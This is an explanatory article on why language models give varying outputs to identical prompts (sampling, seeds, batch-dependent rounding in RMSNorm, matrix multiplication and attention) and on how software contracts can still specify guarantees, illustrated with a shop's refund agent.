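# Why language models give different outputs to the same prompt, and what a contract can still guarantee

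## What a model call takes in, what it returns, and what a contract says about it

A large language model is a program that continues text. A caller, which may be a person or another program, sends it a prompt and some settings and gets back an output, such as an answer, a piece of code or an instruction to other software. The same prompt and settings can produce different outputs because the software around the model often deliberately picks words partly at random. Even after the caller switches this randomness off, outputs can still differ because of how the provider's computers group and process requests.

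A contract is a standard way for software engineers to specify what a component will do. It consists of two conditions, one that must be true before the component runs and one that will then be true afterwards. Contracts are easiest to read when the same input always leads to the same result. A language model often returns different results for the same input, which makes it less obvious what the second condition can be.

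### From prompt to output

Before the model runs, a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and at each step it scores every token in that vocabulary as a candidate for the next token.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary between runs, works through a toy case. The text so far is three tokens, "refund", "order" and "please", and the vocabulary has only four candidates: `lookup_order`, `escalate_case`, `ask_clarify` and `deny_request`. (A real tokenizer would split such names into smaller pieces.) The model passes the three tokens through its layers and produces a short list of numbers representing the context, here (1.0, 0.5). It also has a list of numbers from training for each candidate. For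 `lookup_order` that list is (2.0, 1.0), so its score, called a logit, is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The same calculation, with a small constant added in one case, gives logits of 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 for the other three.

A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks one token. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit, here `lookup_order`. A sampling decoder turns the logits into probabilities, here about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent, and draws from them, so roughly one draw in three picks a token other than `lookup_order`. Before the draw, the decoder divides the logits by the temperature setting. Low temperatures concentrate probability on the top token, and temperature zero is meant to be equivalent to greedy decoding. The draw uses a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces a sequence of numbers determined by a starting value, the seed.

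The decoder appends the chosen token to the text, the model scores the vocabulary again for the longer text, and the loop runs until the output is complete. One different token therefore changes the input to every later step. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 continuations of twenty tokens. Most of them are gibberish, but continuations that differ in only a few tokens can mean quite different things. Hydari and Iqbal give two such outputs that share a format. One makes the surrounding software look up order A173, and the other makes it escalate the case as a refund dispute.

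### Three claims about determinism

The whole call, loop included, fits in one line:

y = f(x, s, b)

Here y is the output, s is the seed, and x is everything the caller sends: the prompt, the model name, the temperature and the other settings. The serving conditions, b, are everything else that affects the computation and that the caller does not set. The most important is the batch, the set of requests that the server processes together in one pass through the model. The serving conditions also include the state of the server's caches, the hardware, the software version and any new model version that the provider installs under the same name.

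The caller fixes x and can sometimes fix s, although Hydari and Iqbal, citing OpenAI documentation from 2023, note that commercial services with a seed setting may describe repeatability as best-effort only. The caller almost never fixes b. Someone who runs a model on their own machines can control much of b, but a customer of a shared service cannot control which other requests arrive in the same fraction of a second.

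People use the word "deterministic" for at least three different claims about such a system.

| Claim | What it means |
|---|---|
| Run-to-run deterministic | Repeating the whole computation with the same x, s and b, including every other request in the batch, gives the same bits. |
| Batch-invariant | A request gets the same bits whatever other requests share its batch and however the server splits up the request's own tokens. |
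| One output per prompt | f(x, s, b) is the same for every s and b that can occur in service. |

"The same bits" is a strict standard: every computed number agrees to the last digit.

Suppose a caller sends a prompt at temperature zero at night, when the server is handling no other requests, and gets the output y₁. At noon the same prompt shares a batch with thirty others, and the output is y₂. An engineer at the provider replays each batch exactly from the logs a hundred times. The night batch gives y₁ every time and the noon batch gives y₂ every time, so the engineer correctly reports that the system is run-to-run deterministic. The caller is also right to say that one prompt gave two answers, because the engineer's input includes the batch, b, which the caller cannot hold fixed.

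Real servers behave much like this, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article that the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025. The company's researchers multiplied the same two large matrices a thousand times on a graphics processor and got bitwise identical results each time. They argue that the usual forward pass (one trip through the model's layers) contains only operations that are repeatable in this way. They attribute most of the variation that users notice at temperature zero to batch size, which changes with the server's load and affects how the numbers round.

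That argument also justifies writing y = f(x, s, b). If a server used operations whose result depended on which processor core finished first, f would not be a function, because x, s and b as defined here would not determine y.

Batch invariance alone does not guarantee one output per prompt. A batch-invariant server still returns varied text if it samples with a fresh seed on each call, and it may return different text after a hardware change. A server can also return identical text without being batch-invariant. In the toy case above, the top-scoring token leads by 2.5 to 1.35, so a rounding difference in the last digit of either number would not change a greedy decoder's choice. A caller whose prompt produces similarly wide leads may see identical text for months on a server that is not batch-invariant, and wrongly conclude that the server will return identical text for any prompt.

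### Preconditions, postconditions and who is at fault

Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* proposed the notation P{Q}R, which means that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. P is the precondition, and programmers now call R the postcondition. The notation doesn't guarantee that Q will finish, so a program that runs forever satisfies it trivially. Anyone who needs an answer has to establish separately that Q will finish.

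Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, turned the logic into a practical method for programmers, treating the caller as a client and the component as a supplier. His example is a Paris courier. The client must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms, no more than 2 metres in any dimension, and pay 100 francs, and the courier must deliver it within four hours. If the package weighs 8 kilograms, the courier has no obligation to deliver it. Likewise, in software, a failed precondition is a bug in the client, and a failed postcondition is a bug in the supplier.

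Under Meyer's "No Hidden Clauses" rule, a client who meets the stated obligations is entitled to the result, and the supplier may not invoke a condition that the contract left out. A language model provider who promised "same prompt, same output", but kept the promise only when the batch was also the same, would be relying on a hidden clause.

Meyer also saw that the scheme is harder to apply to shared systems. Suppose two clients use one queue with limited room. The first client checks that the queue is not full, as the precondition requires, and then adds an item. Between the check and the call, the second client fills the last place, so the precondition fails even though the first client met its obligations. Meyer concluded that preconditions may need to be interpreted differently in parallel computation, and he left the question to later work. A caller of a busy model server has a similar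 problem, but cannot even perform the check.

Hoare's paper offers one way to handle such conditions. Computers in his day differed in what they did when a sum exceeded the largest number they could hold: some stopped, some returned the maximum, and some wrapped round to zero. Hoare advised that a program that depends on one of these behaviours must state it as a precondition, which in the notation above moves part of b into the contract. The program can then be moved safely to any machine that shares the behaviour, and the reader knows where it will break on the others.

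The manufacturers of cars and aircraft, who assemble subsystems from many suppliers, needed contracts for whole components and not only for single routines. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, supplied a definition that is general enough for a language model too. They treat a component M as a set of runs, where a run is one complete history of everything that goes in and out. A contract is a pair (A, G). The assumption A is the set of runs in which the surroundings behave as required, and the guarantee G is the set of runs that count as acceptable. The component satisfies the contract when

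M ∩ A ⊆ G

or in words, when every run that M can produce under the assumption is an acceptable one. Nothing here requires M to have only one run for each input. It also follows that removing runs from M can never break the contract. If a model satisfies (A, G) while it samples freely, any version of it that produces only some of the same runs satisfies (A, G) as well.

*Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018), a later monograph, traces the development of these system contracts from Hoare's logic through Meyer. It argues for them largely on the grounds that they make hidden assumptions explicit. It lists missing information about interference through shared resources as one of the omissions that repeatedly cause trouble between manufacturers and suppliers, and a batch is a shared resource in this sense.

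### A postcondition need not name the output

Hoare wrote that assertions about results usually state general properties of the values and leave the particular values open. His paper therefore gives little reason to think that a contract must be weak because the component's output varies.

A routine that sorts customer records by surname might have the postcondition that the returned list contains the same records as the input, in alphabetical order of surname. If two customers are called Lee, two different lists satisfy it. One program might put the older record first, another the newer, and a third might choose at random on each call. All three satisfy the contract, and client software that relies only on the contract will work with any of them. Hoare likewise concluded that a programmer may replace any subroutine with another that satisfies the same criterion of correctness.

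Because of this freedom, the property must capture what the client needs. If the postcondition is shortened to "returns a sorted list", a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

### The refund agent

The rest of the discussion uses the example of a shop's support agent, a language model connected to software that can look up orders and pay out refunds. The agent may issue refunds of at most 100 dollars and must refuse requests outside the shop's policy. For each customer message, x contains the message, the order record, the policy text, a list of available tools and the settings. The output y is a reply, a command to the refund software, or both.

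A contract for the agent could run as follows.

- **Precondition:** the order record and the policy text in x are correct and up to date.
- **Postcondition:** the agent issues no refund above 100 dollars, and if the request falls outside the policy, the agent refuses it.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) divides a refund rule in much the same way. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorization information, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. The agent breaks its guarantee if it refunds too much after receiving valid information, but if the policy service supplies bad information, the fault lies with the environment.

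Suppose the policy allows refunds within 30 days, and a customer asks for 60 dollars back on a kettle bought two years ago. One run produces a curt refusal and another an apologetic one with a link to the repair service. Both meet the postcondition, and the shop has no reason to care which one the customer gets. A run that pays the 60 dollars breaks the contract, even though the amount is under the limit. If instead the kettle arrived broken last week, the contract permits a refund but doesn't require one, so an agent can pay on Monday and refuse an identical request on Tuesday, or refuse everybody, without breaking the contract. If the shop finds either result unacceptable, it has to add a clause. A clause that requires the agent to pay valid claims is harder to keep, because the agent can no longer safely refuse every doubtful case.

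A supplier can still make promises about y when x does not determine it. Let Y(x) be the set of all outputs that f(x, s, b) can return across the values s and b may take in service. The supplier can promise that every output in Y(x) has some property, such as containing no refund above 100 dollars. A weaker promise is that the property holds with at least a stated probability. The supplier can also write the seed and parts of b into the precondition so that Y(x) contains only one output, and promise repeatability under those conditions. Even twenty tokens allow too many continuations for anyone to check any of these promises by listing the set. A thousand test runs of the kettle request without an improper refund would be only a thousand draws from Y(x), under that day's serving conditions.

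## Random sampling and what a fixed seed controls

Two test runs of the refund agent can differ because the decoder draws each token at random. The caller can partly adjust the probabilities it draws from. A fixed seed makes the draws repeatable, but only if the rest of the calculation stays the same.

### From logits to a random draw

The decoder turns logits into probabilities with a formula called softmax. If candidate i has the logit zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

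pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to one.

Suppose three candidate tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Dividing by a temperature of 0.5 doubles the logits to 4, 2 and 0. The exponentials become 54.60, 7.39 and 1, and the probabilities become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

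At a given temperature, the relative odds of two tokens depend only on the gap between their logits. A gap of 1 gives the token with the higher logit odds of 2.7 to 1 at temperature 1, 7.4 to 1 at temperature 0.5, and about 22,000 to 1 at temperature 0.1. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software that accepts this setting usually switches to greedy decoding or something close to it, as Hydari and Iqbal note. If two tokens tie for the highest logit, a greedy decoder picks one by a fixed rule, typically the one that comes first in the vocabulary.

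In their toy support agent, the chance of `deny_request` is 0.1 percent at temperature 0.5, 1.9 percent at temperature 1, and 7.9 percent at temperature 2. Temperature alone never brings it to zero, because any setting above zero leaves every token in the vocabulary some chance.

Truncation can reduce a token's probability to zero. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probability of the others to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps tokens in order from the most probable until their total probability reaches p, then rescales in the same way. With probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, a top-p of 0.9 keeps the first two tokens, which total 0.91, and rescales them to about 0.73 and 0.27. At temperature 0.5, a top-p of 0.85 would keep only the first token, so the decoder would in effect be greedy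 at that step. Top-p therefore keeps fewer tokens when one is much more probable than the rest, whereas top-k always keeps the same number.

Truncation removes outputs from Y(x), the set of outputs that one request can produce, and adds none. It therefore cannot break a promise that covers every possible output, but it can weaken a promise stated as a probability. In the example, truncation raises the second token's probability from 0.24 to 0.27. If that token begins an improper refund, the improper refund becomes more likely.

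### Why decoders sample at all

Always taking the most probable token, called greedy decoding, often produces repetitive text, as Hydari and Iqbal note, citing 2020 work by Holtzman and colleagues. It can also miss the most probable text. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the most probable continuation has probability 0.5 after A but 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding takes A and produces a text with probability 0.30, although the text that begins with B has probability 0.36.

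Sampling from the full vocabulary has the opposite fault of sometimes picking unsuitable tokens. Each has a tiny chance of being picked, but there are tens of thousands of them. If together they hold 1 percent of the probability at each step, a reply of 100 tokens will contain at least one of them about 63 percent of the time. Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p sampling to exclude these unlikely tokens without going back to greedy decoding.

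Repetition can also be reduced without randomness. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for programmers, describes two penalties that lower the logits of tokens already in the output. The frequency penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each earlier appearance, and the presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount once, however often the token has appeared. With both set to 0.5, the logit of a token that has appeared three times falls by 3 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, which would lower the leading token's logit in the example from 2 to 0. OpenAI cautions that strong penalties can noticeably lower quality.

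Developers could therefore reduce repetition while still decoding greedily, but there are other reasons to sample. People who ask for a second draft usually want a different one, and a program that generates several candidate answers to compare gains nothing from identical copies. AWS's *Request and Response* lists a default temperature of 1 for Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon's cloud service, so a caller there who doesn't change the setting gets sampling.

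Researchers who test models also have a statistical reason not to lower the temperature. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values by Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, recounts Miller's warning against doing so to make test scores steadier. In a true/false example, moving from temperature 1 to zero raised the variance from 1/12 to 1/4. Those figures fit a model whose chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. With sampling, the tester can estimate the chance of a right answer to each question by running it repeatedly. At temperature zero, every question scores either 0 or 1 however often it is repeated, so the tester needs three times as many questions for the same precision.

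### Small chances over a long text

Long outputs rarely repeat exactly, even at a low temperature. Suppose each token has a 0.999 chance of matching a reference text if all earlier tokens have matched. The chance that 1,000 tokens all match is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. For 100 tokens it is about 90 percent, and for 5,000 it is under 1 percent. For all 1,000 tokens to match 99 times in 100, each token would need a chance of about 0.99999.

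Real texts are less uniform than this. Many tokens are almost certain, such as the second half of a long word, and a few have several plausible alternatives. A text with 990 certain tokens and ten that each have a 90 percent chance of matching will be reproduced exactly about 35 percent of the time, nearly the same as before. A few uncertain tokens can therefore account for nearly all the variation in a long reply.

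### What a seed fixes

The seed sets the starting state of the pseudo-random number generator, and each draw advances that state. The decoder lays the token probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and chooses the token whose range contains the next number drawn. With the three candidates at temperature 1, a number below 0.67 selects the first token, a number from 0.67 up to 0.91 selects the second, and anything higher selects the third, so a draw of 0.70 always selects the second.

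Hydari and Iqbal extend this to whole texts. Suppose two servers run the same model, starting with the same prompt and generator state. If they compute identical probabilities, they draw the same number and pick the same token. They then begin the next step with the same text and generator state, so the same reasoning applies to each later token. Hydari and Iqbal's tutorial includes a script that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small, older model, on an ordinary processor. Each copy has its own generator with the seed 12345 and samples 40 tokens at temperature 0.8 from the top 50 candidates. With matching software versions, the copies should produce identical tokens.

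A fixed seed selects one output from Y(x), which may not be a good one. If the refund agent refunds the two-year-old kettle with seed 12345, it will do so on every exact repeat. Slightly different wording from the customer changes the probabilities, so the same seed may then produce a refusal. Seeds are useful for replaying a failure and for checking whether a software change altered the result, but they don't make an improper refund less likely across the range of messages customers send.

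### Where the same seed gives a different text

A fixed seed guarantees identical texts only if the probabilities are also identical, and on a busy server they can shift slightly because rounding depends on the batch. Suppose the boundary between the first and second candidate tokens lies at 0.66524 in one run and at 0.66523 in another. A draw of 0.665235 selects the first token in one run and the second token in the other. Only one draw in 100,000 lands in a gap this narrow, but if every step of a 1,000-token text had such a gap, about 1 percent of the texts would diverge.

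The order of requests can also change the output. Suppose a server shares one generator among all customers, the next three numbers are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.95, and the three candidate tokens keep the same probabilities at each step. A request that arrives alone uses 0.70 and 0.20, which select the second token and then the first. If another customer's request uses 0.70 beforehand, the same request uses 0.20 and 0.95, which select the first token and then the third. A separate generator for each request, as in the GPT-2 script, removes this dependence on order.

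Some servers also speed up generation by having a small model propose several tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. The acceptance rules are designed to preserve the large model's probabilities, but a given seed may still produce different tokens than it would without the shortcut.

Finally, the provider may change something behind an unchanged model name. According to Anthropic's *Release Notes*, the company lowered its default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models in 2025 to improve answers and reduce tool-use errors. After that, the same request with top-p unset sampled from a shorter list of candidates. Anthropic announced the change and explained how to reverse it, which required callers to set top-p to 0.999 in their requests.

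Sending requests through a gateway can also change the output. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested 38 language models on graduate economics problems through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards each request to one of several companies hosting the chosen model. Some of these companies save money by storing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with fewer digits. Two requests with the same model name and seed may therefore run on slightly different weights.

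### What providers accept and what they promise

OpenAI introduced its seed setting in November 2023 as a trial feature for two models. Its instructions, *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), promised only "(mostly) consistent outputs". OpenAI has since archived them, but its *Advanced usage* guide still says callers can get "(mostly) deterministic" outputs by keeping the seed and every other setting the same. Each response also includes a code, the system fingerprint, which OpenAI described as identifying the current combination of model weights, infrastructure and other configuration. If the fingerprint changes, outputs may change too.

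An unchanged fingerprint doesn't guarantee identical output. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud service, describes its own seed setting as a preview feature and promises a "best effort". An older version of Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* says that some variation was "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint both matched. It also says that outputs generally become less repeatable as the caller raises the limit on their length, as expected from the arithmetic for long texts.

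OpenAI may be phasing out the seed setting. In a thread on its forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reported that OpenAI had marked the setting as deprecated in Chat Completions, the older of two interfaces to its models, and that the newer one, Responses, lacked it. A forum post is weak evidence of a company's plans, but OpenAI's *Create chat completion* recommends Responses for new projects and warns that support for settings can differ between models.

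Anthropic has removed sampling settings from its newer models. Its *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* tells programmers to delete temperature, top-p and top-k because requests that contain them now return an error. Callers can still choose an effort level, which influences how much the model reasons before it answers but does not set the randomness of the draws. For models that did accept temperature zero, Anthropic's documentation warned that "identical inputs may produce different outputs across API calls" (quoted by Didenko and colleagues).

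Sonnet 4.6, an older model, still accepts temperature, top-p and top-k settings. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 2026, text from that model might not carry the company's watermark if the caller changes any of them from the default. A plausible explanation is that the watermark works by influencing the choice between likely tokens, which would give Anthropic its own reason to control the sampler.

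The result also depends on how a request reaches the model. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature, top-p and top-k as ignored for Claude Sonnet 5, so a request that Anthropic would reject can succeed through OpenRouter, but the setting has no effect.

| Model and route | What happens to a temperature setting | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, direct | Error | Anthropic |
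| Claude Sonnet 5, direct | Error unless the value is the default | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 5 through OpenRouter | Ignored | OpenRouter |
| Claude Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter | Ignored | OpenRouter |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | Accepted | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 models on Azure | Unsupported | Microsoft, cited by Akimitsu |
| DeepSeek R1 | Accepted, with no effect | DeepSeek, quoted by Akimitsu |

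Several of these are reasoning models, which generate a long intermediate text before the visible answer. Akimitsu requested temperature zero for every answer in the economics exam, then tried to find out which models had applied it. On 17 June 2026 he sent GPT-5.5 a request at temperature 1.5 through the OpenRouter gateway. He says OpenAI's own interface would have returned an error, but OpenRouter returned a normal six-token answer. He also sent DeepSeek R1 the same reasoning problem twice at temperature zero. Both final answers were correct and identical, but the derivations differed token by token, and the lengths of the hidden reasoning differed by about 13 percent.

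These tests are too small to show what the settings do. The GPT-5.5 call shows that the gateway accepts a request with a temperature of 1.5, but one short answer would probably look normal whether or not the model applied it. The two DeepSeek derivations may differ because the model ignored the setting, as DeepSeek's documentation states, or because rounding changed with the batch. A more informative test would send one open-ended prompt many times at temperature zero and many times at a high temperature. If the setting works, the high-temperature outputs should vary clearly more.

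Akimitsu also counts Claude models, when they answer without extended reasoning, among those that apply the temperature setting. This does not hold for at least one entry in his exam, Claude Opus 4.7, which he called through OpenRouter. OpenRouter states that it ignores temperature for that model. His five repeated answers therefore measure how much the model varies at its default settings, not at temperature zero.

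The shop cannot use "best effort" or "mostly deterministic" as a postcondition, because no single changed output would breach it. A successful response also does not prove that the provider applied the shop's settings. If the shop's contract named temperature zero as a precondition and its agent ran on Claude Sonnet 5 through OpenRouter, every request would appear to meet the precondition while the model kept sampling at its default temperature.

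## Why temperature-zero results depend on the rest of the batch

A greedy decoder makes no random draw, so if one prompt produces two different texts at temperature zero, the logits must have differed at some step. They can differ even when the prompt and the model's weights are identical, because the server rounds as it adds up long lists of numbers and does not always add them in the same order.

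### Rounding depends on the order of addition

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. When it adds 4 to 1000, it rounds 1004 to 1.00 × 10³, so the 4 disappears. The exact sum of 1000 + 4 + 4 + 4 is 1012, but adding from left to right loses all three 4s and gives 1000. Grouping the same numbers as (1000 + 4) + (4 + 4) gives 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010.

Models do their arithmetic in floating point, which stores each value with a fixed number of significant digits (the mantissa) and an exponent that sets the scale. Floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), although a + b still equals b + a. Thinking Machines took four numbers between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1, together with their negatives, so that the exact sum was zero. Adding the eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

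The size of the rounding error depends on the number of mantissa bits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares three common formats by storing 1.00012 in each.

| Format | Total bits | Mantissa bits | Gap between 1 and the next larger number | 1.00012 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 7 | 0.0078 | 1 |
| FP16 | 16 | 10 | 0.00098 | 1 |
| FP32 | 32 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 1.00012004 |

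Language models commonly run in BF16, which takes half the memory of FP32 and covers the same range of sizes. FP16 has finer steps than BF16 but cannot hold a number above 65,504. *cuBLAS* (2026), the manual for NVIDIA's matrix library, describes a way to split one FP32 number into exactly three BF16 numbers, which shows roughly how much detail BF16 leaves out.

In another example, Yuan and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives 1.0078, while adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives exactly 1. In FP32, both orders give the same result. Extra digits make such differences smaller and rarer but do not remove them. Even in FP32, the order changes the last digits of the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2.

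Many kernels multiply BF16 numbers but keep the running sum in FP32 and round it to BF16 only at the end. Two orders of addition then usually round to the same BF16 number. But if the two FP32 sums fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, the results differ by a whole BF16 step, so a difference in the seventh digit becomes a difference in the third.

### Is thread timing to blame?

A graphics processor has many cores working at once, and they do not finish in a fixed order. Suppose each core adds its number to a shared total as soon as the number is ready, using an operation called an atomic add. The hardware guarantees that every number is added, but not the order. If four cores hold 1000, 4, 4 and 4, and the total is rounded to three significant digits after each addition, the final total is 1000 if the 1000 is added first or second, and 1010 if it is added third or last.

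A common explanation for varying outputs at temperature zero, which Yuan and colleagues give in their paper, is that the order of a sum is "determined by thread scheduling". In September 2025, Thinking Machines quoted a passage from the same discussion and argued that the explanation does not fit the usual forward pass, which typically contains no atomic adds.

Kernel engineers rarely need them. A server usually has enough separate sums that each core can do a whole one by itself. When several cores do share a sum, the kernel can fix the order beforehand. For instance, to add 100 numbers, five cores can add 20 each, and a final step can combine the five subtotals in a set order, regardless of which core finished first. This slows most operations negligibly. Thinking Machines names one exception among the operations common in language models, the backward pass of attention, which models use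 in training but not when they answer.

This account has good evidence beyond the company's thousand identical matrix multiplications. NVIDIA guarantees that a given version of cuBLAS produces the same bits on every run, on chips with the same architecture and number of cores. NVIDIA also explains that its CUB library adds numbers in a fixed tree by default and uses atomic adds only if the programmer chooses speed over repeatability. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), a study of caching, tested whole models. When requests were sent one at a time and no earlier work was reused, repeated runs reproduced every token and every reported probability in all ten configurations. If thread timing had affected those servers, some of the probabilities should have changed.

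Yuan and colleagues varied the batch size, the type of graphics processor and the number of processors. Each of these can change the order in which the software plans to add numbers, so their results are compatible with either explanation.

Thread timing may still matter on some servers. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) names libraries that use atomic adds or timing-dependent code for speed as one source of variation, and Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, call atomic adds "uncommon" in the forward pass rather than absent. NVIDIA's guarantee for cuBLAS also does not hold when a program runs several queues of work on one chip at the same time, because the library may then pick different implementations. Thinking Machines' statement that atomic adds play no part is therefore too strong if it covers every server, but their argument only requires that a server without atomic adds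 can still give different answers to the same prompt.

### A quiet server and a busy one

Thinking Machines attributes the differences to batch size instead, because the order in which kernels add numbers depends on it. Several groups that build serving software have since accepted this explanation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) calls varying batch size the largest source of the problem, and Gond, Kamath and colleagues give the same explanation in *LLM-42* (2026).

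*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a two-core chip and a request whose numbers form one row, a, b, c, d. If the request runs alone, one core adds a + b, the other adds c + d, and the kernel combines the two sums. If four requests run together, there are enough rows to keep both cores busy, so each core adds whole rows from left to right. If the row is 1000, 4, 4, 4 and every sum is rounded to three significant digits, the result is 1010 when the request runs alone and 1000 when it runs with the other three.

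The other requests in the batch only change how the server divides the work, and their numbers don't enter the sum. This effect can occur on CPUs as well as GPUs, since a server running on either can adapt its calculation to the batch.

Modern servers use continuous batching, which means they admit new requests and drop finished ones between one token and the next. The batch size can therefore change many times during a single reply of several hundred tokens.

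Most operations in the forward pass process each number separately, so the order of addition doesn't affect them. RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention are exceptions because they add up long lists of numbers.

### RMSNorm

Between layers, a model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. RMSNorm (root mean square normalization) rescales the list to a standard size. It squares every number and averages the squares, which requires a long sum. It then divides the list by the square root of that average and multiplies the result by learned weights.

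The simplest kernel gives each token's list to one core. If there are more tokens than cores, each core works through several lists in turn, and the order within each list stays the same. Small batches are harder because they leave most cores idle. On the 114-core chips that Gond and colleagues tested, three customers each waiting for their next token would leave 111 cores idle. A good kernel engineer would then split each list across several cores, which finishes sooner but adds the squares in different groups. The resulting average rescales the entire list, so a change in its last digit can alter many numbers at once.

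vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, includes a version of RMSNorm that explicitly selects a pre-tuned configuration by the number of tokens in the batch. It uses the configuration for the smallest tuned size that is large enough. If engineers had tuned it for 16 and 32 tokens, adding a seventeenth token to a batch of 16 would switch the original 16 to the 32-token configuration too. A different configuration might not change the order of addition, but the lookup rule doesn't ensure that the order stays the same.

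### Matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplications take most of the computing time. To produce one output number, the kernel multiplies the numbers for one token by a column of the model's weights, pair by pair, and adds the products. Engineers call the number of products K. The output is a table with a row for each token in the batch, so its size changes with the load.

A kernel usually cuts the table into tiles and gives each core a tile. With 1,024 tokens, 1,024 outputs per token and tiles of 128 by 128, there are 64 tiles, so 50 of 114 cores would be idle. To use them, the kernel can split each sum into two or more parts and give the parts to different cores, a method called split-K. NVIDIA's library does this particularly when K, the number of terms in each sum, is large compared with the sides of the table, which is more likely when the batch is small. It then combines the parts in a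 repeatable order, but the terms are grouped differently than in an undivided sum.

Tile size can vary too. A batch of 32 tokens fills only a quarter of a 128-row tile, and the rest is padding, so the software may switch to a smaller tile.

The batch size can also affect which instructions the chip executes. Tensor cores are circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in a single step. Their instructions come in several sizes, which may add the products in different internal orders. An instruction designed for 256 rows would waste seven-eighths of its work on a batch of 32. For a single token, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores.

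Thinking Machines showed the effect with a short script. It multiplies one row of 4,096 numbers by a square matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row should be identical, but they differed by as much as 1669.25. Running the script again gives the same difference, so each calculation is repeatable by itself.

That figure is a poor guide to the errors in a working model, because the script's inputs ranged from −1000 to 1000, so a single product could reach a million. Roughly half the products for that row are positive and half negative. When they are added in sequence, the running total climbs to about a billion before falling to less than 1.7 million. Near a billion, neighbouring FP32 numbers are 64 apart, so each addition can introduce an error of up to 32. The script proves that batch size can change the result of a matrix multiplication, but its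 large inputs magnify the change.

With most matrix kernels, a request's position in the batch doesn't affect its result as long as the batch size is fixed. Gond et al. and Zhao et al. call this position invariance, and both groups build their serving systems on it. A variant called stream-K lacks this property because it splits the sums of different tiles at different points to spread work more evenly. Moving a request to another row can therefore change its result even when the batch size is fixed.

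### Attention

In attention, the model compares the current token with every earlier token and takes a weighted average of what it has stored about them. For each token, the KV cache holds two lists of numbers, a key for the comparison and a value for the average. Because the average covers every earlier token, the sums used to compute it get longer as the text does.

While a model generates its answer, each request adds only one new token per step, which leaves little work to divide among the cores. A long conversation could keep one core busy while the others sit idle. Kernels therefore split the earlier tokens among several cores and merge the partial results, a method called split-KV. With 1,000 earlier tokens split into four parts, each core handles 250.

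The number of parts often depends on the batch. Bao and colleagues print the code of a kernel that stores the KV cache in fixed-size pages. If the requests in the batch average at least 32 pages, the kernel divides 528 by eight times the number of requests and rounds up to get the number of parts, with a maximum of 64. It splits a long request into 64 parts when the request runs alone and into nine when seven others are in the batch. With 65 others, it does not split the request. The lengths of the other requests also matter. If the seven others are short enough to pull the average below 32 pages (but not below 4), the kernel starts from 264 instead of 528 and splits the long request into five parts instead of nine.

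In a study of kernels written by AI agents, Bao and colleagues confirmed that 19 of 83 published kernels that process batches gave different results for the same input when the batch changed. The rate may be quite different for the kernels that commercial providers run. In the serving software that Zhao and colleagues used, the standard kernels for RMSNorm and matrix multiplication all depended on batch size, as did attention with split-KV.

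Attention also depends on how the server divides a request's own text. A server normally processes a prompt's tokens together, in a stage called prefill, before it generates the answer token by token. A very long prompt would hold up every other customer, so many servers use chunked prefill, which cuts the prompt into chunks and processes each one alongside other customers' next tokens. For later chunks, attention then has to combine new keys and values with those already in the cache.

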